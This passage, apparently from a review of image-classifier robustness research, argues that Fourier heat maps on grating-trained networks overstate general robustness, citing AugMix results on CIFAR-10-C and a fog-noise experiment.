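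Both teams also use Fourier heat maps to show that their networks have become robust across the spectrum. For a network trained on gratings, such a map mostly tests whether training worked on the kind of image it used. Soklaski and colleagues made their test somewhat harder by withholding one phase and all norms above 2 from training, but the test patterns were still gratings. Adding gratings to AugMix cut the mean error over the heat map at norm 2 from 28 to 9 percent, but it cut the average error on CIFAR-10-C by only one point. Someone who looked only at the heat map would therefore greatly overestimate the improvement in general robustness.

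Soklaski and colleagues ask whether robustness to gratings in one range of frequencies reliably predicts robustness to corruptions composed mainly of those gratings. It did not in the fog-noise experiment, where the network became more robust to coarse gratings but less accurate in fog.
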